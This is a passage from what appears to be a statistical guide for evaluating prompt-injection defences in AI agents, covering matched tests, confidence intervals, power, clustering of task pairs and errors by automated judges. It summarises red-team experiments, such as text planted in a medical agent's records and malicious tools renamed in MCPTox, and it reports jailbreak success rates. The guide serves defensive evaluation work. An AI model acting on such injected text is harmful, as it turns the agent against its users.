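| 1 | 8–1 | 0.039 | 17.5 points |
| 2 | 10–2 | 0.039 | 20 points |
| 3 | 12–3 | 0.035 | 22.5 points |
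| 4 | 13–4 | 0.049 | 22.5 points |

With forty task pairs, an observed difference below 15 percentage points cannot be statistically significant, even if every change goes the same way. If five attacks succeed without a defence and none succeed with it, the p-value is 0.0625. Even a perfect defence therefore cannot produce a significant result when fewer than six of the forty undefended attacks (15%) succeed, so in that case the evaluator needs stronger attacks or more task pairs.

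### Fisher's test and unmatched cells

If the two cells had run different task pairs, there would be no discordant pairs to count. Fisher's exact test is the usual choice for small unmatched samples. The Swahili example has 14 successes in 80 trials. With that total fixed, the probability that four or fewer of the 14 would fall in a given cell of 40 by chance is 7.0%. Doubling that gives a p-value of 0.14.

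Applied to matched cells, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.14 whether the split is 6–0 or 10–4, because it ignores which task pairs the attacks succeeded on. In the 6–0 case, it misses a difference that McNemar's test finds significant. In the 10–4 case, its p-value is slightly lower than McNemar's 0.18. The 10–4 table is unusual because no task pair had a successful attack in both cells, whereas a task pair that is easy to attack in one cell is normally easy to attack in the other.

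Fisher's test is also conservative for unmatched data, which it was designed for. A normal approximation, which divides the difference by its standard error, gives a p-value of 0.08 for the same rates. If one cell has four successes, the other needs twelve for Fisher's test to find a significant difference (p = 0.048). The Wilson intervals for 4/40 and 12/40 still overlap, so even for unmatched cells, a difference can be significant when the intervals overlap.

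It isn't always obvious whether a comparison is matched. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave language models engineering problems, some physically impossible, and counted how many of the impossible ones each model rejected. They call the possible and impossible problems "twins" but explain that these are independent draws from the same generator. McNemar's test would therefore be wrong for comparing the two groups of problems, though it would be right for comparing two models on the same impossible problems.

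The same distinction applies to agents. Forty English task pairs can be matched with their Swahili translations, but not with forty new pairs of the same type.

### The mid-p test

If the true rates are equal, the exact McNemar test gives a significant result no more than 5% of the time, and much less often in small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the error rates of five tests in 9,595 scenarios with equal true rates. In scenarios with 35 to 60 matched pairs, the exact test gave false positives 2.1% of the time on average, and at most 3.1% in any scenario.

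The mid-p version reduces this excess caution in the same way as the mid-p interval. When b and c differ, it subtracts the binomial probability of the observed split once from the two-sided p-value. For a 5–0 split, the exact p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and subtracting 1/32 gives 0.031, which is significant at the 5% level.

The mid-p value of a split equals the exact p-value of the split with one more pair on the larger side. The mid-p value of a 5–0 split is therefore the exact p-value of a 6–0 split, and the smallest significant splits become 5–0, 7–1, 9–2, 11–3 and 12–4. With forty task pairs, the smallest observed difference that can be significant falls from 15 percentage points to 12.5.

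Fagerland and colleagues illustrate the effect with a study of 21 children who had stem cell transplants. Two had overreactive airways before the transplant and eight had them afterwards: seven children developed the condition and one no longer had it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

The mid-p test doesn't guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. If exactly five task pairs change, a 5–0 split in one direction or the other happens by chance 6.25% of the time, and every such split is significant under the test. But the result can never be significant with four or fewer changes, and with six the error rate is only 3.1%. These cases offset each other because the evaluator doesn't choose how many pairs change. Fagerland and colleagues found no scenario in which the test's overall error rate exceeded 5%, and the average rate for 35 to 60 pairs was 3.7%.

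They also considered McNemar's original large-sample version, which divides b − c by √(b + c) and compares the result with 1.96. It detected real differences slightly more often, but its error rate exceeded 5% in 21% of the scenarios with 35 to 60 pairs, reaching at most 5.37%. They recommend this version to anyone who can accept such violations, and the mid-p test in any situation. They advise against the exact test altogether. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI models, also notes that researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.

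The case against the exact test is strong at forty task pairs, where its actual error rate is less than half the rate it allows. The argument for the exact test, as for Clopper-Pearson intervals, is that a guarantee should hold in every case. Either test is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results, as with one-sided bounds.

In Yang and Wang's results, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all twenty physically impossible beam designs and Claude Fable 5.1 rejected fifteen. Since Opus 5.5 missed none, the two models disagreed on exactly five designs, all in its favor. The exact test gives p = 0.0625 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.031, so the choice of test determines whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Evidence this close to the threshold is suggestive at best, whichever test an evaluator had planned to use.

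### Newcombe's interval for a matched difference

A p-value doesn't tell a reader how large the difference might be. Newcombe's hybrid score interval does. Let D be the observed difference. Let L₁ and U₁ be the distances from the first cell's observed rate to its lower and upper Wilson limits, and L₂ and U₂ the same distances for the second cell. The interval is

lower limit = D − √(L₁² − 2φL₁U₂ + U₂²)

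upper limit = D + √(U₁² − 2φU₁L₂ + L₂²)

where φ is the correlation between the outcomes in the two cells:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The difference is smallest when the first rate is near its lower limit and the second is near its upper limit, which is why L₁ and U₂ appear together. The method combines the distances from each rate to its limit like the legs of a right triangle instead of adding them, which is the mistake behind the overlap rule. If attacks tend to succeed on the same task pairs in both cells, φ is positive and the interval is shorter. For unmatched cells, φ is zero.

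In the Swahili example, L₁ = 10.81, U₁ = 15.19, L₂ = 6.04 and U₂ = 13.05 percentage points. For the 6–0 split, φ = (4 × 30 − 6 × 0)/√(10 × 30 × 4 × 36) = 0.577. The lower limit is

15 − √(10.81² − 2 × 0.577 × 10.81 × 13.05 + 13.05²) = 15 − 11.1 = 3.9 points

and the upper limit is 27.7 points. A variant of the method shrinks a positive φ slightly by subtracting n/2 from ad − bc, and gives 2.7 to 28.4 points.

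The table shows all five splits that are compatible with 10/40 and 4/40.

| Split | Attacks that succeed in both cells | Exact p-value | Mid-p value | Newcombe interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 3.9 to 27.7 |
| 7–1 | 3 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 1.6 to 29.0 |
| 8–2 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 | −0.3 to 30.2 |
| 9–3 | 1 | 0.146 | 0.092 | −1.9 to 31.4 |
| 10–4 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.118 | −3.5 to 32.4 |

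In the 9–3 row, φ is zero, so the interval is the same as it would be for unmatched cells. The Newcombe interval excludes zero in the same two rows where the mid-p value is below 0.05. With a 7–1 split, the exact p-value is 0.070 but the interval excludes zero, so an evaluator who reports both will appear to contradict themselves. The mid-p test is a better match for this interval.

Even in the most favourable row, the defence might have lowered the attack success rate by as little as 4 points or as much as 28. In the last row, the interval includes both a slight increase and a drop of 32 points.

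Zhang and colleagues give Newcombe intervals next to their discordant counts. For one open model, enlarging the blank image changed 18 of 100 harmless requests from answered to refused and two the other way. Refusals rose by 16 points, with an interval of 7.7 to 24.9. For GPT-4o mini, replacing a blank image with one that had content changed five requests one way and four the other, and the interval was −4.8 to 6.8 points. The second interval rules out a large effect for that model, which the p-value of 1.00 could not do alone.

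### Several comparisons at once

The chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of comparisons. If four independent tests each had a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. A grid of six languages with three defences has 18 comparisons between a defended cell and the undefended cell in the same language. If those were independent tests with the same 5% risk, the chance would be 60%.

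The Bonferroni adjustment divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With four comparisons, each p-value must be at or below 0.0125. The chance of one or more false positives can't exceed the sum of the tests' individual false-positive risks, so it stays within 5% even if the tests are related. In the exact test, a 7–0 split fails with a p-value of 0.0156, so the smallest split that passes is 8–0, a difference of 20 points. If one pair changes the other way, the split must be at least 10–1. With 18 comparisons, the smallest passing split rises to 10–0, or 25 points.

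Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less likely to find a difference. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and finally 0.05, and stops at the first one that fails. Suppose 10 of 40 attacks succeed with no defence, and four defences tested on the same task pairs give these results:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Split | Exact p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
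|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8–0 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| B | 3 | 7–0 | 0.016 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| C | 4 | 6–0 | 0.031 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| D | 4 | 10–4 | 0.180 | 0.0125 | not reached |

Only defence A passes under Bonferroni, while A and B both pass under Holm. Defence C would have passed if the evaluator had tested it alone. Evaluators have little reason to use Bonferroni when software can apply Holm just as easily. Bonferroni is still convenient for planning, because its threshold doesn't depend on the other results.

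Both adjustments are stricter than they look because the exact test is already conservative. With the mid-p test, a 7–0 split gives a p-value of 0.008, so defence B would pass under Bonferroni as well.

Deciding which comparisons belong together is partly a matter of judgment, and the evaluator should do it before looking at the results. A team that tests 18 combinations and then writes only about the best four has still made 18 comparisons. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, Lin (2026) names a few comparisons as confirmatory, treats most of the others as exploratory, and gives the exploratory p-values without adjustment. Readers then know to regard the exploratory results as leads to follow up.

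An effect may be real even if its test is not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Yang and Wang tested whether models could have spotted the impossible problems from superficial cues in the inputs. None of the tests was significant after Holm's adjustment, but Yang and Wang acknowledge that their sample size limits what the tests could detect.

### The minimum detectable difference

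The smallest observed difference that can reach significance in the exact test is 15 points, but a study needs a larger true difference to have a good chance of observing that much. A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when a particular difference is real. The minimum detectable difference is the true difference at which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

To derive it, give each task pair a score of +1 if the defence stops the attack, −1 if the attack succeeds only with the defence, and 0 if nothing changes. Let q be the true probability of +1 and r the true probability of −1. The true difference is δ = q − r, the variance of one score is q + r − δ², and the standard error of the observed difference is

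SE = √((q + r − δ²)/n)

A 5% test requires the observed difference to exceed about 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that size, the observed one would fall short half the time and power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The condition is therefore

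δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

If every change goes one way, r is zero and the variance is δ(1 − δ). Solving for δ with n = 40 gives 16 points. This approximation is too small for the exact McNemar test, which needs at least six changes. The probability of six or more changes among forty task pairs reaches 80% when δ is about 19 points. For the mid-p test, which needs five changes, the corresponding δ is about 16 points.

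These are the best cases. If the defence also lets through new attacks on 5% of the task pairs, the minimum detectable difference for the exact test rises to about 27 points. Two unmatched cells with rates near 50% need a difference of

2.80 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/40) = 31 points

The required difference is smaller at lower rates. If one unmatched cell has a true rate of 10%, the other must have a true rate of about 35%.

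If the Swahili defence's true effect were exactly the 15 points observed and every change went one way, the exact test would give a significant result only 57% of the time and the mid-p test 74% of the time. Fagerland and colleagues compared the power of these tests across a range of underlying rates and correlations. For 80% power, a 25-point difference needed an average of 49 matched pairs with the exact test and 43 with the mid-p test, while a 15-point difference needed about 113 and 104. They caution that these averages are for comparing tests, not for planning a particular study.

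Two teams that each have 80% power will both get a significant result only 64% of the time, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* points out. In 32% of cases, exactly one of them will, and readers may mistake this for a contradiction.

Low power also makes significant results likely to overstate the true difference. Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate by 5 points and never turns a failed attack into a successful one. With forty task pairs, the exact test will be significant only 1.4% of the time. When it is, the observed difference will be at least 15 points, three times the true one.

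Lin gives a real example of how unstable small comparisons are. On 200 questions, one method of choosing video frames beat evenly spaced frames by 3.5 points. It was right on 22 questions that the simpler method got wrong, and wrong on 15 that the simpler method got right. The minimum detectable difference was 8.5 points, so this comparison could not establish a 3.5-point gain. On the full set of 900 questions, the gain was 1.2 points. When Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full set, the effect reversed sign in 35.8% of them. A matched comparison on forty task pairs would be even less stable for an effect of that size.

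### How much matching saves

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of matching on real benchmark results. Five small open-weight language models answered four benchmarks, which gave ten comparisons between models on each benchmark and 40 in total. For each comparison, Kotawala calculated how many questions are needed for 80% power, first with a matched test and then with Miller's formula for unmatched samples. The unmatched formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the matched test. This ratio was between 1.60 and 2.75 for the middle half of the comparisons and ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 overall.

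At the median, forty matched task pairs would give the same precision as about 86 unmatched ones per cell. The minimum detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the effective number of pairs, so the 31 points for unmatched cells near 50% would become about 21. This improvement requires no extra trials, provided that both cells use the same task pairs and the results are available for each pair.

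Matching reduces the required sample because the two sets of outcomes are correlated. If their correlation is ρ and their rates are similar, matching multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.53 reduces it by a factor of about 2.15. Some power calculators make it easy to apply this correction wrongly. In Kotawala's example, comparing models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 requires 1,028 questions. A user who takes the output of the common program G*Power for unmatched samples and multiplies it by 1 − ρ gets 515, only half the required number. This happens because the program's figure is for each of two samples, while the variance of a matched difference includes the variation from both.

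Matching doesn't make small gaps detectable. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the observed gap was smaller than the minimum detectable difference, even though each benchmark had more than a thousand questions. These 11 included every gap of up to 2 points. In one of them, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with discordant counts of 295 and 249. The large-sample McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, so the choice of test can decide significance even with that many questions. Detecting a true gap of 0.46 points with 80% power would take about 20,000 questions. Kotawala notes that comparing an observed gap with the detectable one adds nothing to the p-value for a single comparison, since each can be calculated from the other. It is more useful for judging whether a benchmark is large enough for the claims people make from it.

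The factor of 2.15 may be too high for attack success rates, because it comes from comparisons of models that mostly had accuracies well away from 0% and 100%. When the two cells' rates differ a lot and one is close to zero, their outcomes cannot be strongly correlated. With true rates of 25% and 10%, the highest possible correlation is 0.58, and at that correlation matching reduces the variance of the difference by a factor of 2.2. If the defence lowers the rate from 25% to 2.5%, the largest possible factor is 1.2. If it stops every attack, matching does not reduce the variance at all.

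## When forty task pairs are not forty independent observations

The intervals and tests so far treat every task pair as an independent observation. That is doubtful when the forty pairs come from crossing eight user tasks with five injection tasks, the kind of design that Chen and colleagues used for *SecPO*. Five pairs that share a user task also share the user's request and much of what the agent reads. If the agent finishes that task without opening the document that contains the injected text, all five attacks fail for the same reason. A cluster of five such pairs provides less information than five unrelated pairs.

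### The design effect

How much less depends on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. It is 0 if sharing a cluster makes no difference and 1 if all outcomes in a cluster are always the same. It is also the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains for repeated runs of agent tasks.

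Suppose a cell has k clusters of m pairs each, so n = km, and each outcome has variance σ². The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

Var(cluster total) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the clusters are independent of each other, their variances add up. The observed rate is the sum of the k totals divided by n, so

Var(observed rate) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

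The first factor is the variance for n independent pairs. The second is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. With clusters of five pairs and a within-cluster correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so forty pairs provide about as much information as 18 independent pairs.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Wilson upper limit, no successes | Wilson interval, observed rate 10% |
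|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 | 8.8% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 28.6 | 11.9% | 3.4% to 26.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 17.4% | 2.6% to 31.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 13.3 | 22.4% | 2.2% to 35.7% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the upper limit for a clean cell is twice as high as for independent pairs. Large clusters reduce the effective sample size even if the correlation is weak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1, where the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

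The same paper warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is an approximation. It recommends the beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own success rate. With eight clusters of five and a correlation of 0.3, this model produces a clean cell 2.5% of the time when the true rate is 14.4%. The exact binomial limit for the effective sample size of 18.2 is 18.4%, so the approximation is too cautious here. Both limits are well above the 8.8% for independent pairs.

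A clean cell can't be used to estimate ρ, because all its outcomes are the same. The evaluator has to take a value from elsewhere, such as the undefended cell, and should show how the limit changes with other values. In chat safety tests the correlation can be high. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, wrote templates for harmful requests and filled the blanks in each with up to five sets of words. Apertus-70B, an open model, gave unsafe answers to every version of 5.8% of the templates, against an expected 0.14% if the versions had failed independently. It answered every version of another 74.2% safely. If each template had exactly five versions, a beta-binomial model would need a correlation of nearly 0.6 to match these figures. Agents may behave differently, but 0.3 isn't an extreme assumption.

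Adding more pairs to a cluster has a limited benefit. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of observations from a single cluster that would equal n₀ independent ones:

n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

This grows without bound as n₀ approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, a user task provides no more information than about 3.3 independent pairs, however many injection tasks the evaluator combines it with.

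The design effect for a single rate doesn't carry over to a matched comparison. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation among the 20 answers to a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. The paper applies this correction to comparisons between different prompts but not to comparisons between models, because all four models answered the same prompts and differences in difficulty cancel out. Matched differences can still be clustered if a defence works much better for some user tasks than for others. The relevant correlation is then the one between the differences. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it this way for repeated runs.

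### Clusters in two directions

Crossing eight user tasks with five injection tasks also creates clusters of eight pairs that share an injection task. Results within these clusters are probably similar too, since some attackers' goals are much easier to achieve than others. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) attacked an agent that writes medical reports. With the agent's original design, 58.8% of attempts to change the diagnosis succeeded, compared with 12.9% of attempts to extract data or hidden instructions.

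Let ρ_u be the correlation between pairs that share only a user task, and ρ_a the correlation between pairs that share only an injection task. If pairs that share neither are uncorrelated, the design effect is

1 + (5 − 1)ρ_u + (8 − 1)ρ_a

If both correlations are 0.3, the design effect is 4.3, and forty pairs carry only about as much information as nine independent ones. The Wilson upper limit for a cell with no observed failures is then 29%.

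A different choice of forty pairs avoids much of this loss. AgentDojo's Workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 14 injection tasks, so an evaluator could use each user task once and each injection task two or three times. With the same correlations, the design effect falls to about 1.6, and the forty pairs give about as much information as 25 independent ones. This also gives forty distinct user tasks for measuring utility, instead of eight.

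### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

Miller's clustered standard error doesn't require the evaluator to assume a value for ρ. It takes the correlation from the data:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two different trials in the same cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum includes every such combination in both orders. If the scores in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

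For example, suppose 40 attacks are grouped by user task into eight clusters of five, and 4 of the attacks succeed. The ordinary standard error is 4.7 percentage points. If all four successes belong to one user task, the clustered standard error is 9.4 points. If they belong to four different user tasks, it is 3.5 points.

The correction can be large. Miller compared the two standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

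Those benchmarks have hundreds of clusters. With only eight, the formula estimates the variation between clusters from eight totals and measures each total against their own average, which makes the estimated variance an eighth too small on average. The estimate is also very noisy, as the difference between 9.4 and 3.5 points shows. Even if the cluster totals were normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on each side would contain the true value only about 89% of the time, or about 85% with five clusters. Replacing 1.96 with a multiplier from the t distribution (2.36 for eight clusters) helps, but attack counts are often far from normal, with mostly zeros and a few large totals. If no attack succeeds, the clustered standard error is zero, just like the ordinary one.

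The cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters instead of single trials. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, uses it with each task as a cluster, because repeated trials of a task had a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. The procedure first averages each task's trials. It then draws the original number of tasks, with replacement, and averages their results. It repeats the draw 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting averages is the confidence interval.

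When there are few clusters, these resamples have few distinct tasks to draw from. If all four successes belong to one of eight user tasks, about a third of the resamples leave that task out and have a rate of 0%. The others have rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, depending on how often the task was drawn. The interval runs from 0% to 30% and depends almost entirely on that one task.

If a cell has no successes, every bootstrap resample also has none, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tests whether a long history makes agents easier to attack. No attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded with or without the history, so the paper labels its bootstrap result "degenerate" and gives no interval. This is better than reporting a zero-width interval, as Neuwinger and colleagues do for several models. For example, they report an attack success rate of 0.0%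 for GPT-OSS-20B on HarmBench's original English prompts, with an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. For 200 independent prompts, the exact upper limit would be 1.8%.

Different methods can also disagree when a result is close to the significance threshold. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), a bootstrap over tasks gave an interval of −0.158 to −0.008 for one difference, which excludes zero, but a test that randomly flipped the signs of the tasks' differences gave a p-value of 0.056. The paper reports both and calls the result borderline.

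The evaluator must also decide what counts as a cluster. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) cluster by the unit they change. In one experiment, they gave neutral names to 36 malicious tools that had names such as "DNSPoisoning". Each tool had five tasks, with three runs per task, for 540 planned runs per version. On GPT-5-mini, the new names raised attack success by 11.7 points, and resampling whole tools gave an interval of 4.4 to 19.1. Treating the runs as two independent samples of 540 would give about 5.8 to 17.5, which is too narrow even though it ignores the matching between versions.

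The AgentDojo experiment treats each task pair as its own cluster, although the 160 pairs in the main analysis use only four injection tasks. The interval for the effect of renaming a tool, −3.7 to 2.5 points, is therefore reasonable for those four injection tasks but probably too narrow for injection tasks in general.

### Running the same task pair again

An evaluator with forty task pairs may run each of them five times and report 200 trials. The result is more precise than a single run of each pair, but much less precise than 200 different pairs. Miller separates two sources of variation to show why. Let x be a pair's own success rate over many runs, and σ_i² the variance of single runs of pair i around that rate. If the evaluator runs each of n pairs K times, the variance of the overall average is

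(Var(x) + average σ_i² / K) / n

More runs shrink only the second term, while new pairs shrink both.

In Miller's example, the pairs' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ_i² is 1/6. Compared with one run per pair, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

| Design | Standard error |
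|---|---|
| 40 pairs, 1 run each | 7.9 points |
| 40 pairs, 5 runs each | 5.4 points |
| 200 pairs, 1 run each | 3.5 points |

The 200 runs of forty pairs give about as much precision as 86 single runs of different pairs. The design effect gives the same answer when the five runs of each pair are treated as a cluster with a correlation of (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. With the correlation of 0.48 from *ClawsBench*, the 200 runs would be equivalent to 68 single runs, and more runs per pair could not raise that number above 83.

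Reruns add no information when a model gives the same answer every time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with 225 items, comes close to this extreme, since the models tested gave almost the same answers on every run at temperature zero. Counting the runs separately would raise the sample size to 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The paper bases its statistics on the items and uses the runs to report how consistently each model answers.

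Reruns are more useful when an agent's behaviour is erratic, especially in a matched comparison, where differences in task difficulty partly cancel out. Miller assumes that two models' success rates on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5 and are otherwise distributed as above. Under these assumptions, running each of forty matched pairs ten times would lower the minimum detectable difference from about 29 percentage points to 15.

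Setting the temperature to zero makes runs more alike, but Miller advises against it as a way to reduce variance. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its rates of correct answers are spread evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so every rate becomes 0% or 100%, and the variance of the rates, Var(x), triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average can shift too. By the same logic, an attack that normally succeeds on 30% of attempts could appear to always fail.

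Karamchandani and colleagues directly measured run-to-run noise on MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool descriptions. Two of their renamed versions were identical byte for byte, and they ran each three times on 203 cases. On GPT-5-mini, the two versions' attack success rates were 1.0 and 3.1 points below the original benchmark's, a 2.1-point difference due entirely to noise.

### Twenty attacks replayed on five models

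Kearns's experiment shows how clustering affects a real claim about a defence. It compares the original medical agent, which can access all the tools and data, with a redesign that splits the work among several restricted agents. Kearns wrote 20 attack scenarios that plant text in the agent's reference records and 20 that plant it in a patient's data fields. Kearns ran each scenario once with each design on each of five language models, giving 100 trials per design for each type of attack.

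| | Reference records | Data fields |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, attack success | 31% (22.8% to 40.6%) | 42% (32.8% to 51.8%) |
| Redesign, attack success | 10% (5.5% to 17.4%) | 25% (17.5% to 34.3%) |
| Trials: stopped / newly successful | 22 / 1 | 21 / 4 |
| McNemar p-value | below 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Scenarios: better / worse / unchanged | 13 / 1 / 6 | 10 / 2 / 8 |
| Sign test p-value | 0.002 | 0.039 |

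The Wilson intervals and McNemar tests treat the 100 trials as independent, but the trials come from only 20 scenarios, each run on five models. If the five results for a scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the interval for an observed rate of 10% would widen from 5.5%–17.4% to about 4.2%–22.1%. Kearns acknowledges the problem and adds a sign test with the scenario as the unit. For each scenario, the test compares how many of the five models failed under each design. It drops ties and applies the same coin-toss calculation as the exact McNemar test. For data fields, the scenarios split 10 to 2, which gives a p-value of 0.039, more than forty times the McNemar value.

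Both results remain significant at the 5% level, so the improvement doesn't depend on counting each scenario five times. The sign test is crude because it counts a drop from five failing models to none on a scenario the same as a drop from three to two. It also cannot correct for the choice of scenarios, which Kearns wrote for this application.

In five trials, the attack succeeded only with the redesign. Kearns notes that these may reflect run-to-run variation, because each scenario ran only once per model. Some of the 43 attacks that the redesign appears to have stopped may also have failed by chance. But if the redesign had no effect, chance would push outcomes in both directions about equally, and a split of 43 to 5 would be very unlikely.

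The same check is possible for forty task pairs, but it is hard to pass. With the eight user tasks as the units, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least six improve and none get worse. With the five injection tasks as the units, even a perfect result gives a p-value of 0.0625, so no defence can pass at the 5% level.

### Errors by automated judges

Many safety evaluations use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful or an attack succeeded. The judge's mistakes bias the observed rate, and a sampling interval does not account for that bias.

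Two error rates determine its size. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If p is the true attack success rate, the expected observed rate is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

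Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The corrected value of an observed 10% rate is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 5.9%. Applying the same correction to both ends of the Wilson interval changes it from 4.0%–23.1% to 0%–21.2%. An agent that resisted every attack would still show two successes in forty on average, so at low rates most apparent successes can be the judge's mistakes.

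A larger sample doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the true rate is 2%, the rate measured with this judge is about 6.7%. Over 949 task pairs, the Wilson interval would be roughly 5.3% to 8.5%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate.

Rates measured with an accurate scorer need little correction. Karamchandani and colleagues wrote their own scorer for MCPTox and measured its sensitivity at 95.3% and its false-positive rate at 0.7% against the benchmark's published labels. Correcting for these errors would change their observed rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 9.0% to 8.8%.

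If the judge's error rates are the same in two cells, the observed difference is smaller than the true difference but has the same sign. With the 90% and 5% judge, a true difference of 17.6 points appears as 15 points. A judge that is stricter with one model's style of answer than with another's could create a difference or hide one.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the judge. Their main judge was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, and they had two models from another family, Llama Guard 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, rejudge a sample of 5,000 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For attack success, kappa was only 0.40 with Llama Guard and 0.46 with Llama 3.3. For refusals of harmless requests, agreement with Llama 3.3 was much higher, at 0.90 unweighted and 0.75 after weighting the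 sample to represent the full evaluation.

Two judges can have a kappa of about 0.4 and still report very different success rates. Suppose one judge finds four successes in forty trials and another counts only one of those four as a success. They agree on 37 of the 40 trials, but kappa is 0.38 and the reported rates are 10% and 2.5%. The disagreement in the study was similarly one-sided. The main judge was stricter and also counted partly compliant answers, and answers with both harmless and harmful uses, as unsafe.

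The main conclusions depended less on the choice of judge than the rates did. Safety training lowered attack success by 8.4 to 13.7 points according to the main judge and by 6.5 to 17.0 points according to the other two. Some effects smaller than two points were not consistent across judges. The direction of a large effect is therefore credible, but the exact attack success rates depend on the judge's threshold for counting an attack as successful.

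The test items can also be mislabelled. In a small study, human experts accepted 91% of the prompts labelled harmful but only 65% of those labelled harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that their figures may overstate how often models refuse harmless requests.

Asking the same judge repeatedly does little to remove its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item on the VerifyBench benchmark. The correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

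Agreement between judges doesn't reveal the error rates either, because two judges can make the same mistake. The error rates have to be estimated from trials that people have checked, and those estimates are uncertain too. If a check of 100 failed attacks finds that the judge counted five as successes, the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate is 2.2% to 11.2%. With a sensitivity of 90%, an observed rate of 10% could then correspond to a true rate from 0% to 8.9%, before any sampling error. In a cell of forty, having a person read all the transcripts is often easier.

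## Claims that one defence works better than another

Kearns's redesign stopped so many attacks that the result held even when the 20 scenarios are treated as the units of analysis. Papers on defences often also rank two defences that both stop nearly every attack, or state that a defence leaves the agent as useful as before, but forty task pairs are rarely enough to support claims this fine.

### Large drops in attack success

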